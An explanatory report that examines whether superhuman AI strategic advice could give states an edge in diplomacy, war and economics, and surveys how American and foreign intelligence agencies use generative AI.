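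To measure that, researchers would have to run the same crisis many times, change the models' instructions between runs, and put human experts through it as well. Even a reliable escalation rate would show how a model tends to act more than how skilled it is, because threatening force is sometimes the right move. A model that never did so could be a poor advisor to a country facing invasion.

Mazarr's trials also set models against each other. Testing the advantage of having an AI advisor would instead require a team of experts with one to play many games against an equally good team without one. The War College seminar with Barry resembled this but lacked a proper comparison. It is unknown whether AI is superhuman at devising strategy.

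### Opponents who adapt, and advice that takes years

Most of these experiments gave people little chance to adapt to the AI. The students in Zhu and colleagues' experiment had at most six rounds to reach a deal. The debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment had time to study their AI opponent and still lost, but the people whose opinions were at stake had no such chance. Foreign governments, by contrast, would have years to study how a rival's advisor worked.

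The Belfer Center's *AI Agents in Diplomacy* (2024) describes a scenario in which diplomats rehearse negotiations against AI versions of foreign leaders, built from their speeches, writings and other records. It also describes how leaders who expected this might respond. They could restrict access to such material, add misleading information, or accept short-term losses to make their plans harder to predict. An advisor that modelled an adversary well might do worse once the adversary knew about it, just as codebreakers lost access to messages when the enemy changed its ciphers. Good forecasts about share prices and elections do not show how an advisor would cope with such deliberate deception.

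AI systems' ability to assess a situation is also largely untested. Predicting what will happen requires understanding the current situation, so a forecasting bot's accuracy is indirect evidence of this ability. But most tournament questions are precise, and much of the relevant information is public. An intelligence analyst may have to work from a few contradictory secret reports, some of them planted by the enemy, without knowing which question matters.

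None of these experiments followed advice on a real policy through to its results. The donations and the students' deals were real outcomes or close to them, but the stakes were small and the results came within minutes or days. It may take ten years to learn whether a trade agreement or an alliance was wise. By then the government would have replaced its AI advisor many times, so it could learn little from the outcome about the advisor it was using.

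## How could better advice become national advantage?

Better advice could help a state get better terms in negotiations, fight more successfully and make its economy grow faster. In each domain, the advisor might also infer rivals' secrets from public information. The size of the advantage depends on how many contests the state faces, how its rivals respond, and how far skill can make up for a shortage of soldiers, factories or money.

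### Diplomacy

In a negotiation, the most useful thing an advisor can provide is an accurate estimate of the other side's reservation point. In the earlier example, states A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and fighting is worth 50 to A. Suppose A does not know how bad a war would be for B, and thinks the most B would concede is equally likely to be anything between 60 and 80. A makes one final demand, and B fights if the demand exceeds that limit. A's best demand is 65, which B accepts three times out of four, so A averages about 61.

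If an advisor could estimate B's limit to within 2 points, A could ask for 2 less than the estimate and B would always accept. A would average 68. A little over half of A's gain would be taken from B, and the rest would come from avoiding a one-in-four chance of war. If the estimate could be off by 5 points, A would average only about 65. Much of the benefit therefore depends on precision. AI systems have not yet shown this much skill against trained negotiators.

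B can also respond by changing its limit instead of hiding it. If its leaders promise voters never to concede more than 60, and would lose office by breaking the promise, B really will fight over a demand for 65. Even if A's advisor detects the new limit perfectly, A would still have to settle for 60.

### War

In war, better advice helps a state by raising its chance of winning or reducing its losses. The planning traps described earlier are one way a state could gain this advantage suddenly. Suppose a retreating army leaves a good road open. The army chasing it gains ground with each of its first five moves, then runs out of fuel on the sixth, far from its depots, and the retreating army turns and attacks. The pursuing army's staff would see the danger only if it planned at least six moves ahead.

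Pruet and colleagues therefore expect a state's military options to increase in jumps, each time its planners can see past another common type of trap. They add that the side that can plan further ahead has good reason to set many traps, because it gains a lot if a trap works and loses little if the rival declines it. For example, if a successful trap gained 10 and a failed one lost 2, setting it would produce a gain on average whenever the rival had more than a one-in-six chance of falling for it. A rival that knew its opponent could plan further ahead might also refuse genuine opportunities, which would further benefit the better planner.

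The argument is strongest where each move has a predictable result. A planner that predicts each step correctly 90% of the time will get seven steps in a row right only 48% of the time. The trap on the open road also fails if the pursuing commander is lazy or cautious and stops after three moves, so planning many moves ahead against a human opponent depends on predicting his mistakes as well as his good moves.

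### Economics

Economic advice works more slowly, but its effects compound. If better decisions about infrastructure, research and energy raised a country's growth from 2% to 2.5% a year, its economy would be 10% larger after twenty years, and 28% larger after fifty, than if growth had stayed at 2%. The country could then pay for stronger armed forces without spending a larger share of its income on them.

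A government's choice of technologies can also free it from dependence on others. Pruet and colleagues give the example of Germany's Haber-Bosch process for making ammonia, which reduced the country's need for natural saltpetre in explosives. They also note that a country could invest too much in the wrong approach to AI and fall behind one that had invested more wisely, perhaps in something else altogether.

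How far AI could improve such choices depends partly on how easy the results are to check. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) consider research problems where a solution is hard to find but easy to test, such as a new method of breaking ciphers. They suggest that a team of six mathematicians might at best produce one promising idea in a year, for about a million dollars. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, each of the AI's ideas costs 30 cents, so it would be worth trying even if it were three million times less likely to succeed than the team's. This calculation overstates the AI's advantage if its thousand ideas are variations on the same mistake.

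Industrial policy is harder to test. A government cannot try a thousand policies and keep the one that works. It tries one, waits ten years for results, and then struggles to tell whether the policy or a rise in world demand caused them. Also, private firms make most investment decisions in a market economy, so a government's advisor can improve only some of them.

### Inferring secrets from open facts

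To infer a rival cabinet's plans without a spy or a leak, an advisor would combine many facts that nobody had thought worth protecting.

Suppose the advisor starts by estimating a 10% chance that a rival is preparing an attack. It then notices five clues, such as cancelled leave and unusual purchases of medical supplies, each twice as likely if an attack is coming. If the clues are independent, the chance rises to 78%. If they all result from one decision, such as holding a large exercise, they amount to a single clue and the chance rises only to 18%. The advisor therefore needs to know which clues are independent, and a rival can exploit any error by planting several that only look independent.

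The rival would have to change its habits to prevent this kind of inference, since a new cipher would not stop it. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told Pruet and colleagues that enemies could find American forces through patterns in how those forces operate.

AI could also make some secrets harder to discover. A breakthrough made inside a small data centre gives outsiders much less to observe than a traditional weapons programme, with its test ranges and thousands of staff. States might therefore learn less about their rivals' scientific discoveries, even as they learn more about those governments' intentions.

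### How small edges add up

A small advantage in each contest can become a large advantage overall if there are enough contests. The table shows the chance of winning more than half of a series of equal, independent contests.

| Number of contests | 50% chance in each | 55% chance in each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% |
| 10 | 38% | 50% |
| 100 | 46% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 49% | 99.9% |

The middle column mostly falls below 50% because two equal sides sometimes tie.

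A trade ministry may handle hundreds of disputes over tariffs, licences and standards in a few years, whereas major powers fight each other only a few times a century. Mazarr imagines a future in which AI strategists trade dozens of moves a day. Rivalry between states would then become a much longer series of contests, and a small edge would count for more.

But the contests are rarely equally important. If one war matters more than 99 trade disputes put together, the chance of coming out ahead is still only 55%. The contests are rarely independent either. Suppose the hundred contests fall into five groups of twenty, and a state wins or loses each group as a whole because every contest in it depends on the same judgement about the rival. Its chance of winning a majority is then 59%, rather than the 82% it would be if all the contests were independent. A state that took all its advice from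 one AI system could easily be in this position, because the system might make the same mistake everywhere.

Small improvements can also matter in a short series if one loss would be disastrous. A state that gets through each crisis safely 90% of the time has a 35% chance of surviving ten in a row. If better advice raised its chance in each crisis to 95%, its chance of surviving all ten would be 60%.

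### Weisiger's case against easy victories

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Weisiger (2025) expects artificial general intelligence to make better and faster decisions than people, but argues that it is easy to overstate what even a perfect intelligence could achieve in war. Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a human can.

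His first reason is that armies learn to be unpredictable. If the enemy varies what it does, no plan works every time, and even the best possible strategist will lose fairly often. He also expects a military AI to have blind spots that a determined enemy would look for, since current systems solve hard problems but fail at basic ones.

Even famously brilliant military plans were gambles. In 1940 Germany tricked the Allies into sending their best forces to the Low Countries while its main attack came through the Ardennes. If French and British generals had realised this sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the attacking army. Weisiger says an AI might have identified the best gamble available but could not have made it safe.

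Prepared defences are another obstacle. Modern firepower destroys troops who gather in one place, and defenders can disperse, hide and give up ground slowly. A perfect planner could find the route through such defences that loses the fewest troops, but Weisiger thinks the losses would still be heavy.

The events of 1940 also support the opposite view. Germany's gamble worked, and France fell in six weeks. The Germans had found a weak place in the Allied defences instead of working out how to break through the strongest part. An advisor that could reliably tell a gamble with a 60% chance of success from one with a 40% chance would be extremely valuable, even though many of the gambles it recommended would fail.

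Weisiger's argument about speed is stronger. He grants that AI could direct drone swarms faster than any human, but argues that every successful weapon becomes the enemy's main target and soon provokes a countermeasure. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) describes an example from Ukraine. In 2024 Ukraine used drones with software that locks on to an image of the target, so Russian jamming no longer stopped them. In 2025 Russia regained an advantage by controlling its own drones through fibre-optic cables, which nobody can jam. An army in such a contest also loses equipment constantly, so it can fight only as fast as its factories replace the losses.

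Weisiger considers cyberattack the most plausible exception, because AI might find and exploit software flaws far better than people can. He still doubts that it could leave an enemy defenceless, partly because governments keep some critical systems disconnected from outside networks. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, agrees that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations, but expects AI to weaken some of the reasons for this shortfall more than others. AI has also advanced since Weisiger wrote. Grossman and Goldman report that in spring 2026 Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found critical vulnerabilities that had gone unnoticed for years. Smaller, specialised models found some of the same vulnerabilities, which suggests that Mythos's lead was not large.

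Nuclear weapons limit what a state can win. Weisiger thinks no rational leader would try to disarm a nuclear rival as long as the weapons are easier to hide than to find and one successful strike could do intolerable damage. Military victory may not bring the desired political result either. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. Better propaganda might not help, because people who suspect that a foreign AI wrote a message may resist it more.

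Weisiger concludes that the gains would be real but limited, and larger against weak armies than against advanced ones. This is convincing for war between major powers, with the possible exception of cyberattack. The conclusion is less reassuring for a small non-nuclear country whose stronger neighbour already has the means to invade and needs only a good plan.

### Can an opponent avoid being outguessed?

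Weisiger's point about unpredictability has an exact version in the game of matching pennies. Two players each secretly choose heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 from the other player if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If the other player chooses at random, with equal chances of heads and tails, the matcher has an even chance of winning each round, whatever he does. A superhuman advisor could not help him, because the other player's choices have no pattern to find.

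But if the other player chooses heads 60% of the time, a matcher who always plays heads wins 0.2 a round on average. An advisor that detected subtler habits, such as switching sides after a loss, could win more. People who try to choose at random tend to alternate too often. A general could toss a coin instead, but he would find it hard to justify to a parliamentary inquiry leaving a city undefended on that basis. Governments also have habits, alliances and budgets that make some choices more likely, and they often have to prepare in public view.

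Most real choices are also less even than heads and tails. Suppose an attacker can strike at either of two passes, and the defender can guard only one. The attacker gains 3 at an unguarded northern pass, 1 at an unguarded southern pass, and nothing at a guarded one. A defender who guards each pass half the time loses an average of 1.5, because the attacker always goes north. The defender does best by guarding the north three-quarters of the time, which cuts the average loss to 0.75 wherever the attacker goes.

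Good advice can therefore help a player randomise with the right odds. But it cannot remove the defender's remaining loss, which comes from having two passes to guard and only one army. Randomising also protects a defender only against the attacks he has thought of. If the attacker's advisor finds a third way through the mountains, randomising between the first two will not protect the defender against an attack there.

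### Skill against material in chess

Chess is a good place to test how far superhuman skill makes up for weaker material, because chess programs, called engines, have been much better than any human for years. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, measured what a weak player gains from occasional advice. He had the engine Stockfish play itself at a rating of 1500, the level of a human past the beginner stage. White could get a few moves from Stockfish at its full strength of 3190, which is better than the world champion.

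Without help, White scored an average of 0.515 a game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. One well-timed move from the helper raised this to 0.705, a gain of about 140 rating points, and two raised it to 0.822, a gain of about 255. To decide when to step in, the helper estimated how much its move would improve White's final result and compared that with what it could gain by waiting. When it stepped in at random moments instead, one move made almost no difference, and even five raised the score only to 0.585.

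Government leaders ask for advice when they know they face a hard decision, but some of the moments when advice would be most valuable may be ones they don't recognise. An advisor that only answers questions would miss those moments. It would need to follow events continuously and interrupt, but rarely enough that leaders keep listening.

The value of advice also depends on how well the recipient can follow it up. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) notes that an engine's evaluation of a position often assumes a precise series of best moves that most people could not find. An engine might rate a position as winning when the person playing it would probably lose. Keren's helper avoided this problem when choosing the best moment to intervene, because it considered how the game would end if the weak players continued unaided. A strategic advisor should likewise recommend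 plans that its own government can carry out, even if a more capable government could do better with a different plan.

Chess games at odds, in which the stronger player starts without a piece, directly test the trade-off between skill and material. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) argued that even superhuman intelligence could not make up for a missing queen. Using an estimate that each pawn is worth about 200 rating points, it calculated that the chess engine AlphaZero would play at about 1500 without its queen, so a grandmaster would easily beat it.

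Engines have since become much better at playing from a piece down. According to *Search-contempt* (2025), before 2023 even the top engines could not consistently beat players rated above 2000 this way. Developers of the engine Leela then trained versions of it to start without a knight or queen, which made it the strongest odds player on record. This shows that the old calculation was too simple, because the value of a piece depends on how both sides play. It does not prove that Leela could beat a grandmaster without its queen.

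When Leela starts a game without a piece, searching more positions before each move helps only up to a point, about 800 positions without a queen and 20,000 without a knight. Beyond that, it starts to play like a normal top engine, which works less well when a piece is missing. A plausible explanation is that a normal engine chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best reply, and a player without a queen loses to perfect replies whatever it does. The weaker side has to steer towards positions where this particular opponent is likely to make mistakes. A materially weaker state would need the same skill, and a good model of its rival could help it do this more than deeper planning would.

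*Diversifying AI* (2023) collects positions that defeat many strong chess engines. In one, the engines fall for a queen sacrifice that also fooled a grandmaster, although careful play wins. This supports Weisiger's warning about unexpected failures.

War differs from chess in several ways that weaken the analogy. Chess has fixed rules, both players see the whole board, and every piece goes where its player sends it. An engine can practise against itself millions of times, while a state may fight one major war in a generation. A losing state, unlike a losing chess player, can build more weapons, find allies or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Most of these differences make skill count for less in war than in chess. But hidden information could make it count for more, because a state can gain an advantage by judging better what it cannot see.

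### War when thinking is no longer scarce

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), from the American research institute RAND, examines what would matter in war if AI made good military thinking plentiful. It considers quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against local command, and cyberattack against cyber defence. It recommends that American forces use AI to exploit large numbers, deception, local initiative and resistance to cyberattack.

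The argument about numbers uses Lanchester's square law, a simple model of battles in which everyone can shoot at everyone else. A force's fighting strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. The numbers are squared because a larger force both fires more shots and gives the enemy more targets to destroy. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* gives an example from the RAND report in which 300 superb aircraft fight 950 cheap drones. If each aircraft is nine times as deadly as a drone, the aircraft have a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones 950² = 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left.

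A crewed Chinese J-20 might cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter. Under the square law, a force with 4.7 times as many aircraft could overcome an opponent whose aircraft were 22 times as deadly. Burdette's team suggests that a ninefold advantage is about as much as any side can expect against a sophisticated enemy. They base this figure on the German Me 262 jet of 1945, which had roughly that advantage over the American P-51.

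The same law shows how much the quality of advice could matter. A plan that made every aircraft 20% deadlier would help only as much as having about 10% more aircraft. But a plan that caught the enemy divided could reverse the result. If 100 aircraft meet 120 equally good ones, they lose. If they can fight two groups of 60 one after the other, they win the first battle with 80 left and the second with 53. The enemy will try not to be caught divided, and real battles are much messier than the model.

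The second reason why better thinking might not bring a clear advantage is that an enemy can hide information, and no advisor can analyse information it does not have. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND report describes "fog of war machines", AI systems that would coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements to confuse an enemy. An article in War on the Rocks adds that a state could mix fakes into its own genuine signals, leaving the enemy few real examples from which to learn the difference. Combining reports from many sensors is also a problem that no known method can solve quickly in every case, although this limit concerns the hardest cases and a good approximation may often be enough.

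For a similar reason, Burdette's team does not expect one brilliant AI general to run everything from headquarters. Units at the front know things that headquarters does not, and their communications may fail. Senior commanders would still set goals and leave the details to the people or machines there. An advisor in the capital would therefore be more useful for deciding whether and where to fight than for directing the battle.

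In cyber conflict, attackers now have the easier task because they need only one flaw, while defenders must protect everything. AI could reduce this advantage by helping programmers write code with fewer flaws, but the AI is also a new target. ScienceBlog notes that an enemy who gained control of the AI guarding a network could control the whole network. A compromised strategic advisor would be worse, since the enemy could use it to mislead the government at the most important moments.

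### Which domain offers the most?

Diplomacy probably offers the most dependable gains from better advice alone. A diplomat can act on good advice without new factories or weapons, for example by asking for slightly more in a negotiation, say 68 instead of 65. States negotiate often enough for these small gains to add up. Each gain is modest because the other side will only accept a limited range of terms, and rivals that feel cheated may become harder to deal with. But a government could start to benefit within months.

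Economics ranks second. Half a percentage point of extra growth, sustained for fifty years, would be worth more than almost any treaty. But that growth is hard to sustain, because governments are slow to learn which policies work and other countries can copy the ones that do. If AI became much better at predicting the effects of economic policy, economics would rank first.

Between rivals of similar strength, better advice probably helps least in war, although discussions of AI advantage often focus on military victory. War offers few chances to use a small edge, the enemy adapts, and the size of each side's forces matters a lot. If both sides have nuclear weapons, even a brilliant plan can achieve only limited aims. Against a much weaker country without nuclear weapons or strong allies, war could instead be where advice helps most, because the stronger state already has the forces it needs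 and good advice might show it how to win quickly and with few losses.

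## How are intelligence and foreign-policy agencies using generative AI?

Generative AI produces text, images or computer code on request. American intelligence agencies use it mainly to search, translate and summarise more material than their staff could read. They have also begun to draft reports with it. The CIA has a chatbot that imitates foreign leaders, a use that comes closer to strategic advice. Officials have announced plans that go well beyond these uses.

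### The cautious years, 2023–24

American agencies were using simpler AI long before chatbots. According to Brown (2024), in *The Incalculable Element*, they relied on basic machine learning to find patterns in large data sets and spot irregularities in overhead surveillance. Chatbots can write analysis as well as sort data. Gleeson (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence for Analysis*, thought chatbots were not intelligent but had great potential for agencies that process so much information. He gave the example of writing a program to analyse data he already knew, which AI would almost certainly do far better than he could, since he was not a programmer. In this example, the analyst still chooses the question and interprets the answer.

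Both articles appeared in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal. By March 2024, when Brown's was published, people in the agencies were hotly debating how quickly and thoroughly to adopt generative AI. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), by the American think tank SCSP and the Australian think tank ASPI, found that some managers of analysts had banned generative AI or restricted it to narrow tasks such as summarising documents. The think tanks considered this short-sighted because they expected later systems to transform the work.

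Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's chief technology officer, was enthusiastic about generative AI but advised treating the models as a "crazy, drunk friend" who has real insights and also makes things up (Fortune, 2024). That is sensible advice for an analyst looking for ideas, but it implies that someone has to check every fact, which uses up some of the time the model saves.

### Search, translation and summary

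The most publicly documented tool is Osiris, which the CIA developed. By May 2024, thousands of analysts across the 18 American intelligence agencies were using it. It works on unclassified material that anyone can find or buy, writes summaries with notes on their sources, and answers follow-up questions through a chatbot. Mulchandani would not name the companies whose models Osiris uses, or discuss what the CIA was doing with classified information.

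Jennifer Ewbank, who used to run the CIA's digital directorate, writes that AI also does much of the work before an analyst types a question, including sorting, translation and transcription (Ewbank, 2024). The language model then summarises the results. An analyst who reads only the summary may not notice a translation error.

The NSA does similar work on intercepted communications. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* reports that the agency's software identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages, so analysts can focus on the relevant messages among millions. Some of this technology is older than generative AI.

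Agencies want such filters because they greatly reduce the number of messages to read, but worry about what the filters miss. Suppose 10,000 messages arrive in a day and 100 of them matter. A filter that catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900 leaves 293 messages to read. Nobody sees the five it missed, which may be the ones least like earlier messages that mattered. In 1941, such a filter might well have classed Tokyo's request for the position of each warship in Honolulu as routine.

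Osiris runs on open material, so it cannot help with secret reports. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the American armed forces, has put a language model called ChatDIA on a top-secret government network. The trade publication ExecutiveBiz reports this second-hand from Federal News Network and doesn't say how many people use the model. The network matters more than the number of users, because an analyst can ask a model to compare an intercepted message with a spy's report only if the model runs where both are stored.

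The DIA also wants to publish faster. ExecutiveBiz quotes Eric Miller, the agency's senior adviser on open sources, as saying that the DIA is trying to use AI to make sense of tens of millions of pieces of data and needs to automate the release of the resulting reports. This could help a military headquarters that needs frequent updates. The extra reports are useful to a president, who has no more time to read than before, only if a person or an AI system chooses well among them.

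The State Department has a chatbot too, called StateChat, which helps diplomats draft, translate and summarise unclassified documents.

### Drafting

On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, revealed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) describes the report in roughly those words, but other accounts go further. Politico's account, reposted by Simple News Channel (2026), calls the report "autonomous", and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says it may be the first with no human involvement.

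A program could produce a report by itself even if an analyst chose the subject beforehand and checked the text afterwards. Neither Defense One nor Politico gives the report's subject or length, or names anyone who read it. The subject matters because assessing whether a rival will go to war would be a much larger step than compiling a weekly digest of foreign newspapers. Ellis's announcement shows that the CIA can produce a report this way, but it doesn't show that the report was good.

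Ellis also said that within a couple of years the CIA would build "AI co-workers" into all its analysis platforms. They would help draft key judgements, the main conclusions at the top of an intelligence report. They would also edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's standards and point out trends. Ellis promised that the co-worker "won't do the thinking for our analysts". That may be hard to ensure, because drafting a key judgement involves deciding what the evidence means and how confident to be. An analyst who starts from the machine's draft is more likely to correct it than to ask whether a different conclusion would fit the facts better.

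Ellis expects that within a decade the agency's officers will manage teams of AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision. The technology may change several times before then.

His only figure for current activity was that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. Politico reported that the agency was testing 300 projects, including data processing and translation. The figure therefore probably includes many trials that never became everyday tools, and a single system that every analyst used daily would matter more than dozens of those trials.

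### Testing judgements and imitating leaders

The AI co-workers can test analysis as well as help write it, because they compare drafts with the CIA's standards. A program could check that a report distinguishes facts from assumptions, considers other explanations and states how certain its conclusions are. Human reviewers do this now, but they get tired and have limited time. The benefit depends on the standards, however, and a report could meet all of them and still be wrong. Mandel and Tetlock pointed out that agencies have hardly tested whether their approved methods make forecasts more accurate.

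A model that misreads a Chinese phrase when drafting a judgement will probably misread it again when checking that judgement. Using a second model from a different company for the check would be safer, though the two may have learned some of the same mistakes from the same websites.

The CIA's most interesting tool for strategic purposes is a chatbot that answers as foreign leaders might. The agency's analysts write profiles of presidents and prime ministers, based on secret and public information, to help predict what they will do. The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprint from the *New York Times*, reports that the agency had developed the chatbot over the previous two years, and it was already available to the CIA in January 2025. The chatbot performs one of the five tasks of strategic advice, modelling the adversary.

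An analyst could try ten versions of a warning on the virtual leader in an afternoon and see which ones drew an angry reply, which might reveal a reaction nobody had considered. But a chatbot will also answer fluently about matters the profile doesn't cover, and it will repeat any mistake in the profile. A virtual Russian foreign minister built from German officials' own assessments in July 1914 would probably have blustered and backed down, as Jagow expected the real one to do.

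Mulchandani praised how quickly and cheaply the CIA had deployed the chatbot, but that doesn't show that it is accurate. The agency could test its accuracy by asking the virtual leader what he will do next month, then comparing the answers with what the real leader does. Asking its human experts the same questions would also show whether the chatbot adds anything to what they know.

AI has a better record at forecasting than at any other strategic task, yet forecasting hardly appears in these public accounts. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, did not mention it in a speech on 30 June 2026, and reports of Ellis's speech include nothing about it except his references to spotting trends. The agencies may be forecasting with AI in secret. If they are not, they are neglecting a use whose results they could score within months.

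### Orders to adopt

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay". According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum also revoked certain restrictions from the Biden administration. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes demand for AI within the agencies as surging.

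Trump gave the agencies 120 days, until early October, to revise how they buy AI so that they could quickly bring in the best models from several suppliers. One stated purpose was to close the gap between what the public and national security staff can use, an acknowledgment that anyone with a subscription might have better AI than an intelligence analyst has at work.

Officials had the same 120 days to create an AI training course, start sharing data and models between agencies, and submit standard methods for testing AI systems. A plan for more computing power was due sooner, in early September, and was to include highly secure data centres and a range for testing AI on national security tasks, if Congress provided the money. These deadlines show what the White House wanted, but they are not evidence that analysts have the tools or that the tools improve their work.

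The memorandum also covers suppliers, which can set their own terms. Earlier in 2026, for example, Anthropic refused to lift limits on military uses of its models. Agencies must now ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can switch off or degrade an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. If the system gives strategic advice, an unnoticed change could be worse than a shutdown. For example, retraining the model halfway through a negotiation could shift its advice from holding out to conceding, even though nothing had changed in the talks.

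Ratcliffe (2026), in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, described the CIA's efforts to buy technology faster. Before he became director, an agency-wide purchase could take 24 months, and the security assessment at least nine more. A tool chosen in September 2023 could therefore have reached officers as late as June 2026, when it would have been long out of date. He wants to complete most purchases within six months, and said the CIA had made nearly 400 in half a year. That total covers all technology, so it doesn't show how much AI the CIA bought or whether anyone uses it.

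*How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) cites a press report that the NSA is also reorganising. It will set up new mission centres, including one for AI, starting in October 2026 and fully working by January 2027, according to the press report. That report relies on an anonymous source, and the plan may change.

### Counting tools and measuring results

Officials have mostly described their progress by citing projects, purchases and users. To find out whether it is gaining an advantage, a government would need to measure speed and accuracy instead.

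Speed is the easier of the two, but it can mislead. If an analyst spends a fifth of her time drafting and AI halves that, she saves a tenth of her week, and her report may still wait just as long for approval. If AI also cut her search time from half her week to a quarter, she would save about a third of her week in total. This is one reason to expect more from tools such as Osiris and ChatDIA than from better drafting, as long as they find the right documents.

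To measure accuracy, an agency could give the tool to half its teams, chosen at random, and ask every team for numerical probabilities on the same questions. The Canadian study shows that scoring analysts' ordinary work this way is practical. Random choice matters because the first people to volunteer for a new tool are often the most capable or curious, and they might have outperformed their colleagues even without it. The test should also record how often analysts overrule the model and whether they are right to, because if they accept all its answers, the test measures only the model's accuracy.

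### Outside the United States

Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, was also using AI by 2024, as Semafor notes. In a joint newspaper article that September, its chief and the director of the CIA said that their services used generative AI to summarise material, suggest ideas and find important information in large amounts of data. Osiris performs the same kinds of task. The two chiefs gave no user numbers or results.

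In 2024, researchers with links to China's armed forces published a paper about ChatBIT, a model for military questions that they had adapted from Llama, which the American company Meta lets anyone download. They wanted ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence, and hoped to extend it later to strategic planning and command decisions. The paper does not show that any Chinese commander uses ChatBIT.

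Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, trained a language model on large numbers of intercepted Palestinian conversations, according to press reports in March 2025. The unit wanted to use the model to answer questions about particular people and analyse intercepts. Like ChatDIA, the model works with secret material, but it was also trained on that material. This may teach it dialect and slang that public text rarely contains, but its answers may also reveal secrets to users who are not authorised to see them.

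In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. It was to analyse decisions as ministers made them and offer technical advice. This role is formally very close to that of a strategic advisor, but a cabinet seat does not show what the system does in practice, which might be anything from checking draft laws for inconsistencies to advising ministers on how to deal with Iran. To judge its influence, outsiders would need to know how often its advice changed ministers' decisions.

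### Who does the thinking?

Intelligence officers disagree about how much of their work they should give to machines. In *AI and Expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst who writes under the pen name William Martin describes intelligence as work that decision-makers themselves delegate. A president cannot sit in on a foreign cabinet meeting, so he relies on an intelligence service to observe events for him and work out what they mean.

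An analyst who asks AI to summarise or draft is delegating work that the president has already delegated to the analyst. The president may then not know which conclusions came from an expert with twenty years' experience and which came from a model. That is harmless if tests have shown that the model is better than the expert. Otherwise, the president will trust the report more than it deserves.

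Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, argues that people should keep the work of interpretation, which she considers the core of an analyst's job. This work includes forming hypotheses, weighing rival explanations, judging confidence and bringing out disagreement. She argues that AI cannot think, and points out that a language model will generate text denying that it can create new knowledge. This is weak evidence, because a model's description of itself depends on its training and can easily be wrong. AI systems that match professional forecasters also do some of the work she reserves for people, whether or not it counts as thinking.

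Her warning that analysts may give too much weight to AI assessments that sound authoritative is more persuasive. It would apply even to an excellent model, since an analyst who stops checking will miss its errors.

*Emergent Intelligence* (2025), another article in the CIA's journal, takes nearly the opposite view. It proposes teams of people and machines that would eventually devise strategies together. Agencies now tend to collect information, analyse it and then report it, whereas these teams would do all three at once and adjust continuously. They could react much faster to a crisis, but supervisors would have fewer natural pauses in which to catch mistakes. A wrong guess about a rival's plans might redirect satellites and reach ministers before anyone had questioned it. This is a proposal for a possible future and does not describe how the CIA works today.

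Present use is therefore still far from strategic advice to leaders. Osiris and ChatDIA help analysts assess a situation, and the virtual leaders help them model an adversary. None of the American agencies described here has confirmed using AI to compare policy options for the president or recommend concessions in a negotiation. Better models alone would not change this at the CIA, because its analysts traditionally tell presidents what is happening and what may follow, but leave recommendations to others.

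An AI policy advisor is more likely to appear first among a leader's own staff, or on the leader's phone. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a newspaper that he quite often used ChatGPT and a French rival, Le Chat, for a second opinion. He asked them what others had done and whether his government should consider the opposite course. This was advice on choices, and he needed no new intelligence system to get it. His office said he did not give the chatbots sensitive information, which limits how much they could help with a secret negotiation.

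## What stops a state from acting on good advice?

Governments often fail to act on good advice. The leader may not ask for it or may not believe it. Agencies may withhold facts that would have changed the advice, laws and budgets may change too slowly, and the organisations that receive the orders may be unable to carry them out. A superhuman advisor would face all these obstacles, though it might help a government overcome some of them.

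### Leaders who do not listen

Leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argued that major intelligence failures come mainly from the psychology of leaders, not from analysts missing the relevant data, though inquiries after a surprise attack usually look for a fault in the intelligence services.

One of his cases is the war of October 1973, when Egypt and Syria surprised Israel. Israeli commanders had thought an attack more likely that May than they did in October. No attack came in May, and David Elazar, the chief of staff, lost credibility in his arguments with intelligence officers. In October he was right to worry, but he could no longer persuade his colleagues.

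Even a perfectly calibrated advisor could lose a leader's trust when the attacks it warns about don't happen. Suppose it correctly estimates a 30% chance of attack on three separate occasions. There is a 34% chance (0.7³) that no attack happens on any of them, and a government that then stops listening will miss the fourth warning.

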